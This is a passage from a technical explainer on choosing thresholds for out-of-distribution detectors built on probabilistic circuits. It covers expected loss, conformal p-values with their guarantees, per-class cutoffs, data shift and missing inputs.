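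The common convention of allowing 5% false alarms also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, though researchers seldom present it that way. In this example, with 1% OOD inputs, that cutoff minimizes expected loss only if a miss is about 37 times as bad as a false alarm.

When 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector based on the SVHN-trained circuit raises 495 false alarms and catches 24 OOD inputs, or about 21 false alarms per catch. Using it is better than accepting every input only if missing an OOD input does more harm than about 21 false alarms.

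Under an inversion, the equation gives the cutoff with the highest expected loss instead of the lowest. If the detection rate never exceeds the false-alarm rate F, then the expected loss C(t) is at least (1 − π)aF + πb(1 − F). This bound is a weighted average of the losses from flagging everything and flagging nothing, so no cutoff has a lower expected loss than the better of those two policies.

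In practice, an operator seldom knows π and almost never knows g, so most ways of setting a cutoff do without one or both.

### Where the cutoff comes from

| Method | Data it needs | What it controls | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By eye | A histogram of scores | No error rate | Another person may choose differently |
| Quantile or conformal p-value | ID inputs kept out of training | False-alarm rate | A change in the ID data |
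| Best F1 | Labelled ID and OOD inputs | Balance of precision and detection on those inputs | Different outliers, or a different share of them |
| Lowest expected cost | Labelled inputs, the base rate and both costs | Average cost | A change in any of these |
| From the model | Only the trained circuit | False-alarm rate on the circuit's own samples | A circuit that fits the data badly |

Peharz and colleagues chose the threshold by eye, which was enough to pick out odd digits to display but does not set a target for new data.

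A cutoff tuned on labelled outliers depends on which outliers are used. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images, which closely resemble CIFAR-10, so the cutoffs needed to catch them also flagged 19.6% of ID images for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP. These cutoffs missed far fewer of the easier OOD images, as the last column of their results shows, but SNGP's false alarms would bring little benefit to an operator worried mainly about house numbers. If the validation outliers are easier to detect than the real ones, the detector misses more than expected.

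The best cutoff also depends on the share of outliers when the criterion is F1, which Nielsen and colleagues used for their hallucination detector. In the first example, the cutoff with the best F1 is −347 if 50% of the validation inputs are OOD and −405 if 1% are. Using −347 in a system where 1% of inputs are OOD gives a false-alarm rate of 12% and a precision of 7%.

A cutoff computed from the circuit needs no extra data, but errors in the circuit make it inaccurate. In the batch test of Bhumika K and colleagues, these errors raised false-alarm rates well above target on large batches of real data. The same problem affects single inputs. The circuit that makes each of 1,000 pixels white with probability 0.1 flags 5% of its own images at a cutoff of −359. If the true probability is 0.11, the same cutoff flags about 29% of real images. Using a quantile of held-out scores as the cutoff would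 have corrected for this, because those scores come from real images.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn the held-out quantile into a test with a proven false-alarm rate. Score n held-out ID inputs with the trained model. The conformal p-value of a new input x is then

u(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1).

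For example, if 11 of 1,000 held-out inputs have a log-likelihood no higher than that of x, the p-value u(x) is 12/1,001, or about 0.012. If x is ID, the chance that u(x) ≤ α is at most α, for any α.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 50 of 1,001 is 50/1,001. *ConfHit* (2026) explains that this holds if training does not use the held-out inputs and if those inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

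Unlike a cutoff computed from the circuit, this test meets its false-alarm target even if the circuit fits the data badly. But, like any threshold set at a quantile of held-out ID scores, it does not guarantee any detection rate. Under an inversion, most OOD inputs get p-values near one, so the test misses them while still meeting its false-alarm target.

For a single input, flagging p-values of α or less is the same as using a quantile cutoff with the right rank. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses scores that are higher for less familiar inputs. It sorts the N held-out scores in ascending order and sets the cutoff at the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. With 1,000 inputs and α = 5%, this is the 951st score, or the fiftieth-lowest log-likelihood. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a target of 5% needs at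 least 19 held-out inputs and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999.

One detector tested in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) raises an alarm only when an input scores higher than all n held-out inputs. On average, this gives one false alarm per n + 1 inputs. But a single outlier in the held-out data can set the threshold too high, and the detector may then miss real faults or notice them late.

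### How far to trust the 5%

The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, but an operator has only one. Bates and colleagues note that the true false-alarm rate varies between sets, following a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of held-out inputs, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. At a target of 5%, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points with 100 held-out inputs and 0.7 with 1,000. Novello and colleagues checked this on SVHN by dividing most of its more than 530,000 extra images into 53 held-out sets of 10,000. They measured the false-alarm rate for each set and found the spread that the theory predicts.

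An operator who wants more certainty about the false-alarm rate can use a stricter cutoff. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the rate at or below α with a chosen probability. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a 5% target and 90% certainty, the operator flags any input that scores below the 41st-lowest held-out score instead of the 50th. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 4.1%, but the detector also catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

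This correction is for a cutoff fixed in advance. Someone who picks a cutoff after seeing the scores needs a bound that holds for all cutoffs at once, which Bates and colleagues also provide. That bound is more conservative. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90% certainty, it raises an ordinary p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

The same uncertainty affects benchmark results. Novello and colleagues recomputed AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark to be 99% sure of not understating the false-alarm rates. Most AUROCs fell by one or two percentage points, which is often more than the difference between published methods.

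Conformal p-values can also be used to control precision when the base rate is unknown. Given the p-values of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most α, again on average over held-out sets. This needed proof because the p-values all depend on the same held-out inputs and so are not independent.

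The procedure can't make a weak score precise and can only leave inputs unflagged. In the example with 24 correct alarms and 495 false ones, 519 of 10,000 inputs have p-values of 0.05 or less. The procedure would flag all 519 only if α were at least 0.96, which means the operator would have to accept that nearly every alarm is false.

Other ways of combining the p-values are less robust to dependence between them. Fisher's method assumes independence, so if an operator uses it to test a batch three times as large as the held-out set, the actual false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

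### When the ID data change

All of these guarantees fail if new ID inputs no longer resemble the held-out ones. Suppose a camera ages and the log-likelihoods of ordinary images in the first example drop by 20 nats. The cutoff of −366 then flags 12.6% of those images instead of 5%.

The operator might notice the extra alarms but could not tell the cause from their number, because the detector flags practically the same share of all inputs, 12.5%, when the camera is fine and 10% of inputs are OOD. Someone has to look at the flagged images to find the cause.

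*ConfHit* cites several versions of conformal p-values that handle known changes in the inputs. They weight each held-out input by how much more common its kind has become, so the operator must be able to estimate the change. This is realistic for a planned change, such as a move from one city to another, but not for a shift nobody has noticed.

### A cutoff for each class

Separate cutoffs can help in the earlier example, where log-likelihoods are around −300 for sandals, −400 for coats and −350 for foreign images that look a little like sandals. Suppose sandals and coats are equally common and the log-likelihoods in each group have a standard deviation of 20.

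A shared cutoff of −426 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 10% of the coats, hardly any sandals, and fewer than one foreign image in 10,000. Giving each class its own cutoff with a 5% false-alarm rate would put the cutoffs at −333 for sandals and −433 for coats. With these separate cutoffs, the detector catches 80% of the foreign images if the classifier labels them as sandals, and the overall false-alarm rate stays the same.

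A circuit with one root per class makes it easy to set a separate threshold for each class. The conformal guarantee holds for each predicted class if the operator groups the held-out inputs by predicted label, as the detector will have to do in use. Grouping them by true label would break the guarantee, because misclassified inputs would be in one group during calibration and another in use.

Setting a separate cutoff for each of the ten classes leaves only about 100 of the 1,000 held-out inputs per cutoff, so the false-alarm rates become less certain. The gain also depends on which class the classifier predicts for an input it was never trained to recognise. If it labels the foreign images as coats, the detector detects almost none of them.

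Setting a separate cutoff for each class doesn't protect against changes in the data either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies that tuned per-class confidence cutoffs on data like the training data, for systems that locate objects in street scenes. After the data shifted, most of one system's errors were missed objects. Neither study's cutoffs guarantee a miss rate under the new conditions.

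### Missing inputs

A fixed cutoff also fails when a circuit scores incomplete inputs, because a likelihood over fewer variables is usually much higher.

In the 1,000-pixel circuit, complete ID images score −325.1 on average, and the 5% cutoff is −359. If half the pixels are missing, the average rises to −162.5, with a standard deviation of 14.7. An ID image would then have to score 13 standard deviations below average to be flagged, so in practice none are. The detector also misses many OOD images. For example, if pixels are white with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, a complete image scores about −545 and is always flagged, but an image with half its pixels missing scores about −272 and passes.

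Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of observed pixels overcorrects for the missing ones. The cutoff becomes −0.359 per pixel, but an average over fewer pixels varies more, so more in-distribution inputs fall below it. The false-alarm rate is about 13% with 500 pixels observed and about 30% with 100. In real images, the average also depends on which pixels are observed, because a background pixel that is nearly always black contributes much less to the log-likelihood than a pixel in the centre.

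A better remedy is a separate cutoff for each pattern of missing variables. For the half-observed images, it would be about −188. There are far too many patterns to prepare cutoffs in advance, so the operator can wait until an incomplete input arrives, hide the same variables in every held-out input, recompute the likelihoods, and use them to calculate the new input's conformal p-value. With 1,000 held-out inputs, this takes 1,000 extra passes through the circuit.

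Setting the right cutoff separately for complete and half-observed images restores the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't recover the evidence lost with the missing pixels. If pixels are white with probability 0.12, the detector with these cutoffs flags 67% of complete images and only 42% of half-observed ones.

Setting the cutoff on held-out images with the same pixels hidden also assumes that whether a pixel is missing doesn't depend on its value. Suppose a faulty sensor loses 60% of the black pixels but only 40% of the white ones. About one in seven of the remaining pixels is then white, instead of one in ten, so ordinary images look too bright. Hiding the same positions in the held-out images doesn't reproduce this, because it hides pixels regardless of their color. A cutoff meant to give 5% false alarms would then flag about 85% of ordinary images. The missing-pixel test by Peharz and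 colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it deleted pixels at random and measured only classification accuracy.
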